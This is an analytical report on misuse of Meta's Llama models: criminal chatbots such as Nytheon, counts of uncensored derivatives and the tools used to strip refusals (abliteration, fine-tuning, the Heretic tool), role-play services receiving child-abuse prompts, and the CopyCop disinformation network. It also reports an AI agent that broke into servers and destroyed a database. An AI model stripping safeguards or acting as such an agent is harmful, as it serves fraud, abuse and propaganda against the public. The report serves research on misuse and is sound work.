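Nytheon AI is the clearest later case of criminals building on Llama. Simonovich (2025) described it that June in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, for the security company Cato Networks. Nytheon's operators ran it on Tor, a network that hides a website's location, and advertised it on Telegram and on XSS, a Russian hacking forum. Simonovich examined the site's code and traffic, retrieved details of its models and exchanged messages with one operator, whom he judged to be a Russian speaker from a former Soviet country.

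Nytheon offered six models, three of which came from Llama:

| Nytheon's name for it | Purpose | Built on |
|---|---|---|
| Nytheon Coder | Long texts | Llama 3.2 |
| Nytheon Vision | Reading images and screenshots | Llama 3.2 Vision |
| Nytheon AI | Respectable answers | Llama 3 |
| Nytheon GMA | Summaries and translation | Google's Gemma 3 |
| Nytheon R1 | Reasoning and mathematics | Reka Flash 3 |
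| Nytheon Coder R1 | Programming | Alibaba's Qwen2 |

Despite its name, Nytheon Coder was mainly for writing prose, and the model for programming came from Alibaba. Llama's contribution was therefore more suited to phishing than to malware. The operators set up five of the six models to comply with illegal requests, but left the safety training of the sixth, Nytheon AI, mostly intact. Simonovich thinks they used Nytheon AI when they needed the service to look legitimate.

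The operators used a version that a Hugging Face user had made for uncensored fiction and role-play, SC Media reports, so they didn't need to uncensor the main Llama model themselves. That version probably broke Meta's Llama 3.2 rule against removing safety measures even before the operators used it, but it was available on Hugging Face.

Simonovich says the service could support tailored phishing, malware that keeps changing its form, and forged documents. He shows convincingly what the service contained, but he publishes no test of what it produced and names no victim. The article also recommends Cato's own products as a defense, so the company has some reason to emphasize the danger. Cato Networks (2025) also found WormGPT variants running on Grok and Mixtral that same month, so Llama's place in this market isn't assured.

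### The search for an actual attack

Investigators do not appear to have shown that the attacker used a Llama derivative in any widely reported attack on a named victim in 2025 or 2026. In several of the best-known AI-assisted attacks, the attackers used other models or the model was not identified.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1220* describes LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team reported and linked with moderate confidence to the Russian hacking group APT28. While running, it used Qwen rather than Llama to generate commands. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, connects break-ins in April and June 2026 to attackers who used several models, including Claude and GPT-4.1, to solve problems during their campaigns.

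Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) describes something closer to the autonomous attack that Meta had judged unlikely with Llama 3. An AI agent broke into a server, moved on to a second one, and encrypted and destroyed a database, correcting its own mistakes as it went. It relied partly on a flaw from 2021 and an unchanged default key. The article names neither the victim nor the model, and nothing points to Llama in particular. If the model were a Llama derivative, the case would be strong evidence against Meta's low estimate for Llama 3.

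The lack of a known case is weaker evidence that attackers didn't use Llama than it would be for ChatGPT. Investigators can see when malware contacts a hosted model, as LAMEHUG did, but someone who writes phishing emails with Llama on a home computer leaves no such trail, and the emails don't reveal which model wrote them. Some attacks using Llama have probably gone unrecognized, though it is impossible to say how many or whether the model made much difference.

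### What could contradict Meta's finding

Meta found no significant hacking uplift when it tested the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, which none of these services is known to have used. FreedomGPT ran on Llama 2, and Meta had said only that its findings on cyber weapons for that model were marginal. Strong results from a smaller or older Llama would still cast doubt on Meta's finding, since the 405-billion-parameter model should be more capable.

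The many advertisements are not evidence against the finding, because a seller can promise anything. FraudGPT, for example, advertised one of the longest lists of features but apparently had no product.

Sales are only slightly better evidence. WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 in less than two months of 2023, but Lin and colleagues were among the buyers who paid and got nothing. There are no comparable figures for FreedomGPT, though its listing attracted steady good reviews. Repeat customers would suggest that the service was useful, but not that it was more useful than a free model or a search engine.

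Lin and colleagues also argue from price, noting that the most expensive service they found cost $199 a month while a ready-made worm sold for $399. But the worm is finished malware, and the chatbot may or may not help someone write malware, so the comparison would show a saving only if the chatbot's customers ended up with something that worked as well as the worm.

Meta described Llama 2 as marginal, and the quality of a chatbot's output could contradict that only through a comparison. The phishing experiment came closest to making one, but it compared finished emails and websites rather than people with and without the tool. The chatbots did worse. FreedomGPT's results on code fit Meta's description, although compiling a program is not the same as carrying out an attack.

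An actual attack would be the most persuasive evidence of uplift, particularly if seized records showed that a gang had repeatedly failed to break in until it started using a Llama derivative. No such case is publicly known. The finding of no significant uplift is therefore untested outside Meta, especially for versions fine-tuned for hacking.

Meta's forecast about phishing is also plausible but unconfirmed. FreedomGPT could write a readable phishing email most of the time, and Nytheon's Llama models were probably better, so criminals could plausibly use Llama to send more of them. But nobody has publicly traced a phishing campaign to Llama. There is more evidence for the Llama 2 researchers' broader warning that people could turn to chatbots for help with cybercrime, since FreedomGPT offered its model for that purpose on a hacking forum and apparently had satisfied customers.

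## The spread of uncensored Llama versions and their use in sexual role-play services

People who make uncensored models advertise them for sexual role-play far more often than for hacking. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 3,446 models whose tags or descriptions mentioned explicit role-play and 413 that mentioned offensive cybersecurity. Many of the models in the study are based on Llama, though estimating how many takes some work.

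### Counting uncensored models

Lin and colleagues used the relationships between models to identify uncensored ones on Hugging Face. Testing every model was impractical because the site hosted about 700,000 language models by June 2024, and each takes at least ten minutes to install. The researchers collected 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and "lewd", along with 1,309 datasets used to train them. They linked each model or dataset to the ones it came from. They then trained a program to label the models, using 2,436 whose status seemed clear from their listings, half uncensored and half safety-trained.

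The program turns each description into a list of numbers and combines the lists of related models and datasets:

h′ = α1Wh1 + α2Wh2 + ... + αnWhn

Here h1 to hn are the lists for a model and its relatives, and W is a grid of numbers that the program learns. The weights α1 to αn add up to 1 and set how much each list counts. If a model's description is vague but its developer trained it on a collection of toxic answers, the program can give that dataset a large weight and label the model uncensored.

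The classifier labeled 11,598 models uncensored in data through July 2025. It was right about 99% of the time on models with known labels, but that figure probably overstates its accuracy, because models whose status is openly stated are the easiest to classify. It also wrongly labeled Meta's own Llama-3.2-1B uncensored, apparently because the model's description includes a disclaimer about its output.

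Lin and colleagues then sampled 48 uncensored models and sent 55 harmful prompts to each one and to the safety-trained models they came from. The uncensored models answered 69% of the prompts, compared with 23% for the safety-trained models. The researchers counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so some of the answers may have been useless.

Of the 11,598 models, 8,647 (about three quarters) are compressed copies, which leaves 2,951 others. The total also includes base models, which nobody "uncensored" because they never had safety training. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1 from the French company Mistral AI, is the most downloaded model on the list, with nearly 20 million downloads. The ten most downloaded models account for about 47% of the list's downloads, and none of them seems to descend from Llama.

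10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report from an AI security company, uses a narrower definition. It counts a model as an original only if somebody deliberately weakened its safety behavior, and counts compressed copies separately. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything published by 15 prolific producers. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. The report found 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets for January 2024 to early March 2026.

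10a Labs didn't check GPT-5's labels against human judgments, so the error rate is unknown. This is a serious weakness, since GPT-5 excluded 30% of the search results as irrelevant and could easily have excluded too many or too few. The two studies reached similar totals partly by coincidence, because they covered different periods and counted different things.

### Llama's share

Lin and colleagues identified a model's architecture (the design of its network) from a configuration file that developers often publish with the weights. Only 5,294 of the 11,598 models had this file. Of those, 2,820 (53%) used the Llama architecture, 1,158 used Mistral and 553 used Qwen2.

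These figures don't show that 53% of uncensored models come from Meta's weights, because another company can train a model from scratch with the same architecture. The models with no configuration file may also have a different mix of architectures.

10a Labs looked at which base model each entry came from, which is more useful here. It traced 57% of entries to Western models and 38% to Chinese ones. Llama made up 52% of the Western entries whose base model it could identify. Multiplying 57% by 52% gives Llama about 30% of the whole, assuming that the unidentified Western entries are similar to the rest. The same calculation works for the other large families:

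| Model family | Share of its group | Approximate share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | 52% of Western | 30% |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 80% of Chinese | 30% |
| Google's Gemma | 17% of Western | 10% |
| Mistral AI's models | 15% of Western | 9% |

Llama and Qwen were therefore about level over the whole period, but Chinese base models' share of new repositories (the pages on which people publish models and datasets) rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Since then it has moved between 43% and 51%.

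10a Labs gives no quarterly figures for Llama. If Llama had made up 52% of Western entries throughout, its share of new repositories would have fallen from about 51% to between 25% and 30%. This is a rough guess, because Llama's share may have changed relative to Gemma's and Mistral's over that period.

The number of new uncensored Llama models may have grown even as Llama's share of uncensored models fell. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models of all kinds per month before Heretic, a tool for removing models' censorship, came out in late 2025, and about 338 per month afterward. If Llama's share fell from half to a quarter, the number of new uncensored Llama models would have risen from about 45 to about 85 per month.

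10a Labs attributes much of the increase to Heretic, which lets people remove a model's refusals with a single command. Before that, they needed some understanding of how a model represents refusals internally. People used Heretic to make 132 models in its first month, more than half of that month's original uncensored models. Some of them would probably have made uncensored models with other tools, so Heretic can't account for the whole increase, but the timing and size of the jump suggest that it mattered a lot.

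10a Labs thinks producers turned to Qwen because it was widely available, not because they preferred Chinese models. The evidence on individual producers fits this. Huihui-ai, one of the largest, used Chinese base models for 61% of its originals, while two other large producers still mostly used Western ones.

### Why removing a model has little effect

The original uncensored models in the 10a Labs study had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each. The people who compress models are mostly not the ones who uncensor them, so compressed copies can remain available after the maker of an uncensored model deletes it.

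Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies. 10a Labs concludes that action against a few such accounts would affect availability more than action against the producers, most of whom have published only one model. One of the three accounts, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs writes that these models persist elsewhere but doesn't report how many of the 936 still have a duplicate.

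Copies also move between websites. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of their 11,598 models (33%) on at least one of five other hosting sites. Meta reportedly sent the Heretic project a legal notice that got Llama derivatives removed from the pages the project controlled, but Meta would have to find the owners of many other accounts to reduce the supply much. Hugging Face acts mainly on reports from users, and it had marked only 17% of the models in the 2025 study as not suitable for all audiences.

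### The applications people build

Both teams also looked for software that uses these models. On GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that run on an uncensored model or recommend one. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. Of all the applications, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were document-processing tools. Only 92, or about 6%, were for sexual role-play or storytelling.

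The 25% figure deserves some skepticism. A language model sorted the applications, again without a human check, and the "malicious" category included fraud and malware but also content that exploits the lack of safeguards. There was no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarizes private documents could at best count as ambiguous.

Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review GitHub applications by hand. They found 229 that used uncensored models and classified 14 (6%) as malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. Most of the rest had harmless purposes. The two studies differ on how common malicious applications are and what they do, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how "malicious" is defined.

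Neither figure is specific to Llama. For example, 30% of the applications in the 10a Labs study used Dolphin, a family of uncensored models. Some Dolphin models are based on Llama and others on Mistral's models, so an application's use of Dolphin doesn't show which company's weights it relies on.

Code on GitHub may never reach an ordinary customer, so services with their own websites are better evidence of commercial use. Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and found 188 websites that seemed to offer uncensored text. By reading settings pages and user discussions and watching web traffic, they identified the models behind 65 of these. Fifty-two used at least one uncensored open-weight model:

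| Service offered | Number of the 52 websites |
|---|---|
| Sexual role-play | 37 |
| Uncensored chat | 15 |
| Help with hacking or malicious code | 10 |
| Sexual storytelling | 8 |

Some websites offered several of these services. The sample probably exaggerates the share of sexual role-play, because two of the seven directories list only sexual chatbots. The sample also leaves out the 123 websites whose models the researchers couldn't identify.

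Lin and colleagues describe sexual role-play as a malicious service and list it among "cybercriminal activities". That classification is too broad for judging whether people misused Llama, because Meta's policy doesn't ban erotic fiction between an adult and a chatbot, and such fiction is legal in many countries. The 37 websites therefore shouldn't all be counted as violations.

The researchers found that 25 of the 52 websites used models whose licenses forbid commercial use, such as noncommercial Creative Commons licenses. They classed the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 licenses as allowing commercial use with some limits, and didn't check whether the websites followed Meta's list of banned uses.

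### MythoMax, the most popular model

MythoMax-L2-13b was the uncensored model these websites used most, running on 18 of the 52. In *MythoMax-L2-13b*, Gryphe describes merging two models, MythoLogic-L2 and Huginn, to make it, and calls the result good at role-play and story writing. In the simplest kind of merge, each number in the new model is a weighted average of the matching numbers in the old ones. For example, if the matching numbers are 10 and 20 and the first model has a weight of 0.7, the new number is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. Gryphe used a different ratio for each of the model's 363 blocks of numbers. Merging requires no training, so a hobbyist can do it cheaply.

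MythoMax almost certainly comes from Llama 2. Gryphe calls MythoLogic-L2 the "Llama 2 sequel" to an earlier merge, and MythoLogic-L2 includes Nous-Hermes-Llama2-13b. *MythoMax L2 13B GGUF*, the page for a compressed copy, also lists Llama 2 as the base and includes Meta's license.

The second most popular model, lzlv_70b, ran on ten websites and is almost certainly a Llama 2 derivative too. *Midnight Rose 70B v1.0 2.4bpw h6 exl2* gives the recipe for merging lzlv_70b with other models, using Llama-2-70b as the base. This kind of merge works on the differences between each model and a common base, so it makes sense only if lzlv_70b also came from Llama-2-70b. The third most popular model, a Dolphin model built from Mistral's Mixtral, ran on six websites.

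After Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, Gryphe wrote that it was time for MythoMax to "slowly fade away", but it apparently hadn't by the time of the 2025 study. Gryphe's page has shown only 2,032 downloads in a month, far fewer than Mistral's models. Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model, though, because a website can serve all its customers from one download.

The count of websites has a similar problem because Lin and colleagues identified which models customers could choose but not how often they chose each one. Of the 52 websites, 41 offered a choice of models and 37 included safety-trained or closed models such as GPT-4o.

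### Muah.AI

Lin and colleagues examined one role-play service, Muah.AI, in more detail. It had over 14,000 active users, according to the statistics on its Discord server, where customers talk to each other. Membership cost $19.99 to $99.99 a month. The researchers found 183 accounts that had reported paying since September 2023, which they treat as a minimum.

Muah.AI offered two models under the names "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)" ("not safe for work"). The researchers concluded from discussions on Discord that these were dolphin-2.8-mistral-7b, which is based on a Mistral model, and dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b, which is based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They believe Muah.AI renamed the models to hide their origins, although a business might also do this to keep its menu simple. Customers on higher tiers could also use GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

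In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that data hacked from Muah.AI included users' prompts describing child sexual abuse. Muah.AI banned such prompts and had begun to remove them, but Lin and colleagues found that some users tried to get around the ban by describing a character as an adult while implying that she was a child.

This is good evidence that people tried to use the service for something Meta bans. It is weaker evidence about Llama, because the service also ran a Mistral derivative and the account doesn't show which model received those prompts or what output it produced. If the Llama 3 derivative produced sexual content about children, that would break Meta's ban on child sexual abuse material, at least where such text is illegal, and probably its wider ban on exploiting children.

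The problem extended beyond Muah.AI. Lin and colleagues write that 29 of the 37 sexual role-play websites had character prompts that could be used for child sexual abuse. "Could be used" is a loose standard, though, and they don't report how many of the prompts described a child.

### What exposed servers revealed

Researchers rarely see what people type into these services. In March 2025, the cybersecurity company UpGuard (2025) searched the internet for badly configured servers running llama.cpp, free software for running open-weight models on ordinary computers. It found about 400 servers, of which 117 let anyone read the users' prompts. Most of the 117 were tests or had no recorded prompt, but three ran long sexual role-plays.

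Two of the three were busy, so UpGuard recorded their prompts once a minute for 24 hours. After removing duplicates, it had 952 messages from 108 scenarios. The scenario count is approximate because UpGuard made it by comparing the first 100 characters of each message. Five of the scenarios involved sexual content about fictional children, some as young as seven.

WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) reports that UpGuard couldn't identify the services behind the leaks. Greg Pollock, UpGuard's research director, thought the services were probably small and possibly run by individuals. The prompts show that people used these models for such scenarios, but one day of prompts from two servers is too little to tell how common the scenarios are elsewhere.

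The AI Incident Database lists Meta as an alleged developer in this case and LLaMA as one of the systems involved. The name of the software isn't evidence for that, because llama.cpp runs models from many companies. The names of the models on the three servers are better evidence:

- Midnight-Rose-70B is a Llama 2 derivative, judging by *Midnight Rose 70B v1.0*, the page for an early version, which states that the model inherits the Llama 2 license from its base models.
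- L3.3-Nevoria-R1-70b is a Llama 3.3 derivative. SteelSkull, in *L3.3-Nevoria-R1-70b*, explains that "L3.3" stands for Llama 3.3 and that the model also draws on DeepSeek-R1.
- Magnum-72b probably isn't a Llama derivative, because Meta has never released a model with 72 billion parameters.

UpGuard doesn't report which two of the three servers were the busy ones. But it found scenarios involving children on two servers, and each of the three ran a different model, only one of which seems unrelated to Llama. If the model names are accurate, at least one of the two servers with these scenarios must have used a Llama derivative. This is more direct evidence than the Muah.AI case, where the prompts could all have gone to another model.

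### What Meta's child safety tests covered

Child safety tests helped Meta make the released Llama 3 model safer, but they didn't measure what the model would do after somebody removed its refusals.

Lin and colleagues came closer to measuring this. Their prompts included five about child abuse. Uncensored models answered 66% of these and safety-trained models 21%. They also compared models with the ones they came from, for each method of making an uncensored model:

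| How the developer made the model | Harmful prompts answered by the source models | Harmful prompts answered by the new models |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 21% | 78% |
| Abliteration | 13% | 68% |
| Merging | 62% | 66% |
| Compression | 72% | 68% |

Fine-tuning and abliteration greatly increased compliance. Merging and compression had little effect, because most of the source models were already uncensored. The results show that a test of a safety-trained model can be a poor guide to how its derivatives behave. They don't give a failure rate for Llama, because the samples were small, with 12 new models for each method, and included models from several companies.

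Developers could make some role-play models without removing any refusals. The recipe for Midnight Rose, for example, starts from the pre-trained Llama-2-70b, which never had the chat model's safety training.

Meta published few tests or warnings about altered or unprotected models, and those concerned hacking, phishing and toxic text. It published no forecast about role-play services or about how altered copies would respond to sexual requests involving children. Its assessments did not cover those uses, so the cases above neither confirm nor contradict its child safety findings.

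The gap is hard to excuse for Llama 3, even though Meta could reasonably have assumed that a model without refusals would comply and that testing one would add little. MythoMax and other role-play derivatives of Llama 2 had been public since 2023, so Meta had examples to test months before it released the next version. Its researchers had also tested a model without safety tuning for the phishing study. They could have given the same model to the child safety experts and published how often it produced prohibited content, without publishing the content itself.

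## CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites

CopyCop is a network of websites that pose as local newspapers, broadcasters and fact-checkers and publish Russian propaganda, mostly to weaken Western support for Ukraine. It is also known as Storm-1516, Microsoft's original name for it. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the network probably generates articles with an uncensored version of Llama 3. One of the two candidate versions is dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b, which Muah.AI apparently offered its customers for sexual role-play.

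### Who runs it and who pays

Recorded Future thinks the websites' operator is very likely John Mark Dougan, a former American sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia in 2016. It says he has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

The United States sanctioned the think tank for interfering in the 2024 presidential election. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, GRU money helped build and maintain an AI server, kept at least 100 fake news sites running and paid part of the rent on the apartment that housed the server. The think tank wanted its own server because foreign hosting companies would have blocked its work. The Treasury names neither Dougan nor any AI model, so its statement supports the claims about money and self-hosting but not the link to Llama.

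In 2024 Dougan said that he owned several of the sites but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation. His denial has since become harder to believe. In November 2026 hackers published data from his devices, and *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516* (Hock, 2026) reports that the data confirms the think tank financed his work. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), which also draws on his hacked correspondence, describes him as a Russian disinformation asset. The EU had sanctioned him in December 2025, the same month Russia gave him a medal, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*.

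### How it rewrites the news

CopyCop takes most of its articles from real news sites. A language model rewrites each one, translates it if necessary and adds a political slant. The network then publishes the result on its own sites, often under the name of an invented journalist. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) counted more than 1,000 of these journalists and found that rewritten articles appeared within 24 hours of the originals.

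The operators carelessly left evidence of their process in what they published. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes more than 90 articles on one site that still contained the instruction to the model to rewrite the text "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". The originals came from two French outlets, La Croix and TV5Monde. Another leftover passage said the article should sound cynical about the US government and NATO and present Russia and Donald Trump favorably. The names of image files often contained the original headline, which also revealed the source.

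These rewritten articles are mostly filler that makes a site look like a working newspaper. The operators then use some of the sites to publish a much smaller number of invented stories. People seem to write or produce these stories themselves, often with a forged document or a video of a fake whistleblower. In April 2024, for example, a site called the London Crier claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought Highgrove, King Charles's house, for £20 million. One social media post about the claim got over 250,000 views in a day.

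### From commercial AI to a private server

In spring 2024, Recorded Future judged that CopyCop was very likely using OpenAI's models. By September 2025, it thought the network was very likely running uncensored models on its own hardware. The change probably began before 2025. The Treasury describes the AI server as part of the effort to influence the 2024 election, and Recorded Future credits the Washington Post with first reporting the network's use of Llama 3, in October 2024.

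A private server has the advantage that no AI company can read the requests or close the account. Dougan also complained about the available models. At a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025, he said there were no very good AI models for amplifying Russian news and that Russia needed to train models without Western bias.

Recorded Future thinks the switch left CopyCop with a model that was worse at following instructions, which can happen when a model's refusals are removed. CopyCop's operators wanted the model to return articles as JSON, a format that labels each part of a text so that software can process it. Some published articles instead contain the model's confused replies to this request. Recorded Future's explanation is plausible, but the network published many similar mistakes when it was apparently using OpenAI's models, so the cause may have been that nobody checked the articles.

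### The evidence for Llama

Dougan himself gave the most direct evidence. At the Moscow roundtable, he said he had asked TASS, a Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune models "originally trained in the West", and he mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. He had little reason to invent this, but he is not a reliable witness, and his mention of the model doesn't prove that it wrote the articles on CopyCop's sites.

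Recorded Future found technical evidence that he was running models privately. In March 2025, a website tied to him had a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with self-hosted models. In a June interview with French television, he showed a script that called Ollama, which also appeared in the code of the Chinese monitoring tool. Both programs work with models from many companies, so this is much stronger evidence that he hosted his own models than that he used Llama.

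The next clue was a model-generated note in an article published on 19 February 2025, which said that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023. Recorded Future looked for a Llama model whose training data ended at around that time and settled on Llama 3.1 8B, for which it gives a date of March 2023. The match is approximate, and models often give the wrong date for themselves, as Recorded Future acknowledges.

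Recorded Future also seems to have confused Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. Meta gives March 2023 as the date for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and December 2023 for Llama 3.1. Both of the uncensored models that Recorded Future names have "Llama 3" in their titles, and its summary calls them versions of Llama-3-8b. The model was therefore more likely Llama 3, which also fits the leftover note better.

Recorded Future chose the two models, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, because they were the most popular uncensored versions on Hugging Face and in Ollama's library. That makes them sensible guesses, but CopyCop could have used one of the many others or made its own, particularly if Dougan did fine-tune a model on TASS articles.

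The report is inconsistent about how certain this is. Its key findings say that CopyCop is "likely" using both models, but its detailed discussion says only that one of them is "potentially" in use. The second wording fits the evidence better. CopyCop very likely hosted its own models, and it is fairly likely that at least one came from Llama 3, but saying which particular derivatives it used is close to guesswork.

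Researchers might be able to get better evidence by having each candidate model rewrite the same news articles and training a classifier to tell the results apart, as Lin and colleagues did for criminal chatbots. The data from Dougan's devices might also help, if it includes his scripts or a list of the models he installed.

### How much it publishes

Recorded Future found at least 200 new CopyCop websites in 2025, on top of 94 aimed at Germany that it had already reported, and puts the total for the year at over 300. That total probably overstates the number of separate publications, because more than 35 of the around 140 entries on its list of French sites are mirrors, extra addresses that show the content of another site on the list. Without them, the total would be closer to 260.

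The network also began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, on sites for an invented fact-checking organization called Truefact. Recorded Future sees this as a sign of how valuable language models are to propagandists who want new audiences. But the operators might have used a model other than Llama for these languages, since Meta released Llama 3 mainly for use in English.

CopyCop's output was already large before Llama 3 came out. By March 2024 the network had uploaded over 19,000 articles, not counting those on DCWeekly, Dougan's older site. If most appeared after 19 January, when the operators registered a web address for their fake Boston Times, that is about 1,900 a week.

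For comparison, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency, with a staff of 400, published almost 1,000 items a week at its height around the 2016 US election. It isn't known how many people work on CopyCop, but the regular hourly uploads suggest that software does much of the publishing. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's contribution, because the agency's staff had to invent personas and argue with people online, which takes more effort than rewriting the news. A simple program could also copy thousands of articles without AI. The language model adds translation, slant and enough rewording to make the copying less obvious.

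### How many people it reaches

Very few people seem to share the rewritten articles. In June 2024 Recorded Future found that CopyCop's AI-generated content had spread little or not at all on social media, except for content on one French site. It judged such content unlikely to affect the election as much as the targeted stories. A year later, only six of 35 new sites aimed at Americans had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were only republishing rewritten news.

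The invented stories do much better. iPress's *Storm-1516 перетворила російську дезінформацію на конвеєр*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Bloomberg identified more than 190 of them between August 2023 and March 2026, with hundreds of millions of views in total. One post, which falsely linked Zelensky to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, got 2.9 million views. The Odessa Journal reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, attributed 24 major false claims about the war in 2025 to the network, and 15 to the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik combined.

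Politicians have sometimes repeated the stories. Meduza's *«Шторм-1516» — самое мощное оружие России в войне дезинформации* (2026), a Russian summary of the same investigation, describes a false report from November 2023 that associates of Zelensky had bought two yachts with stolen military aid. J.D. Vance, then a senator and now vice president, repeated it when explaining why he opposed further aid to Ukraine. Meta released Llama 3 five months after that story appeared, so CopyCop had one of its greatest successes without that model.

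The stories spread mainly through X, and much of their reach depends on a few large accounts. One account with over 630,000 followers posted nearly 60 of the stories. Generating text at low cost doesn't create an audience that large. View counts don't measure how many people believed a story, or how many had already made up their minds about Ukraine.

AI may help with some of CopyCop's invented stories as well as the filler. In June 2025 a CopyCop site called Silver City News published an "exclusive" about Russian plans for a massive attack on Ukraine. The article ended with a note from the model about how it had rewritten the text. Two other Russian propaganda networks picked up the story, but that is weak evidence that ordinary readers saw it.

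*Generative propaganda*, the best available test of AI's effect on readers, studied a Russian-linked propaganda site before and after it adopted AI tools. With the tools, the site produced more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. DCWeekly fits the description of the site, and if it was the one studied, the tools were probably OpenAI's. The result suggests that AI can increase the volume of propaganda without making each article less convincing. However, survey participants have to read the articles, while most of CopyCop's rewritten articles seem to have few readers.

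Large numbers of unread articles could still have indirect effects. People are more likely to believe a claim they have encountered several times, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* gives this as a reason to worry about AI rewording, but the same person would have to come across several of the copies. Recorded Future also warns that chatbots may absorb CopyCop's claims from search results or training data and mistake its many sites for independent sources. Dougan has described this as a goal, but Recorded Future doesn't measure whether CopyCop has achieved it.

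### What Meta had said

CopyCop confirms the Llama 2 researchers' warning that people could use conversational AI to generate misinformation. This holds even if Recorded Future is wrong about Llama, because the network had almost certainly used some company's language model by early 2024. The evidence that the network used Llama is weaker, but if it did, it broke the license's ban on disinformation.

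Meta's published Llama assessments never measured how much the models would help a network like CopyCop run influence campaigns. Meta did comment on generative AI in its adversarial threat reports, which describe covert networks it has removed from its platforms. In August 2024 it concluded that generative AI had given such networks only incremental gains in productivity and content generation. That conclusion was based on what Meta had seen so far from any company's models and wasn't a forecast of how people would use Llama. Meta would also have had a limited view of CopyCop, which spread its stories mostly on X.

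CopyCop's record with readers supports this judgment, since its best-known successes relied on invented stories and influential accounts. The judgment looks more doubtful for productivity. A network that can publish nearly 2,000 rewritten articles a week, with much of the work automated, has increased its output more than slightly, even if the articles are poor and hardly anyone reads them.

Most of that gain came before the apparent switch to Llama. Recorded Future says CopyCop's methods improved only marginally between 2024, when the network already used AI, and 2025. It lists self-hosted models among the marginal improvements and says they make the network more resilient. On this evidence, Llama gave CopyCop a model that no company could take away, but probably didn't make its propaganda much more effective.

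## Meta's approval of Llama for US and allied defense

China's military researchers used Llama without Meta's permission. In November 2024 Meta permitted similar work by the US government and its contractors, and within a year it extended the permission to nine allied countries, NATO and European Union institutions. Meta's ban on military use still applied to everyone else.

### How the exception grew

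On 4 November 2024, Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to companies that support them. He named 14 such companies, including Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, the arms maker Lockheed Martin and the data company Palantir. Until then, Meta's ban on military use had applied to the US Army as much as to China's. The announcement came three days after the Reuters report on ChatBIT and one day before the US presidential election.

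Clegg mentioned America's "closest allies" without naming them. NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* (2024), a Bloomberg story, reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the same access for the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The list did not include Israel. The four countries and the United States make up the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership.

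In September 2025, Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions to the allies approved to use Llama (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the company might add more countries "in consultation with the US government". Military access therefore depends partly on American foreign policy.

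Meta extended the approval to Europe, but the Llama 4 license excludes EU companies. Kaplan doesn't say whether Meta waived this restriction too. If it didn't, a British contractor could build a product on Llama 4, while a German one would have to use somebody else's product or an older, text-only Llama.

Also in September 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government, added Llama to OneGov, a program that saves agencies from negotiating separately with each supplier. Llama is free, so there was nothing to buy, and GSA (2025) concentrated on verifying that the models meet federal requirements. Washington Technology's *Meta offers agencies access to its open source AI models* (2025) notes that Llama was already public, so agencies mainly gained the assurance that it meets those requirements. The arrangement covers every federal department,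 which would include the Pentagon, but GSA's announcement doesn't mention military operations or give any test results.

In August 2026, Meta's policy for Llama 3 still banned military use, so military users still needed the exception. Meta released Muse Glimmer that month without any list of banned uses, so Meta's terms allow any country's army to use that model without an exception.

### Whether Meta changed its policy

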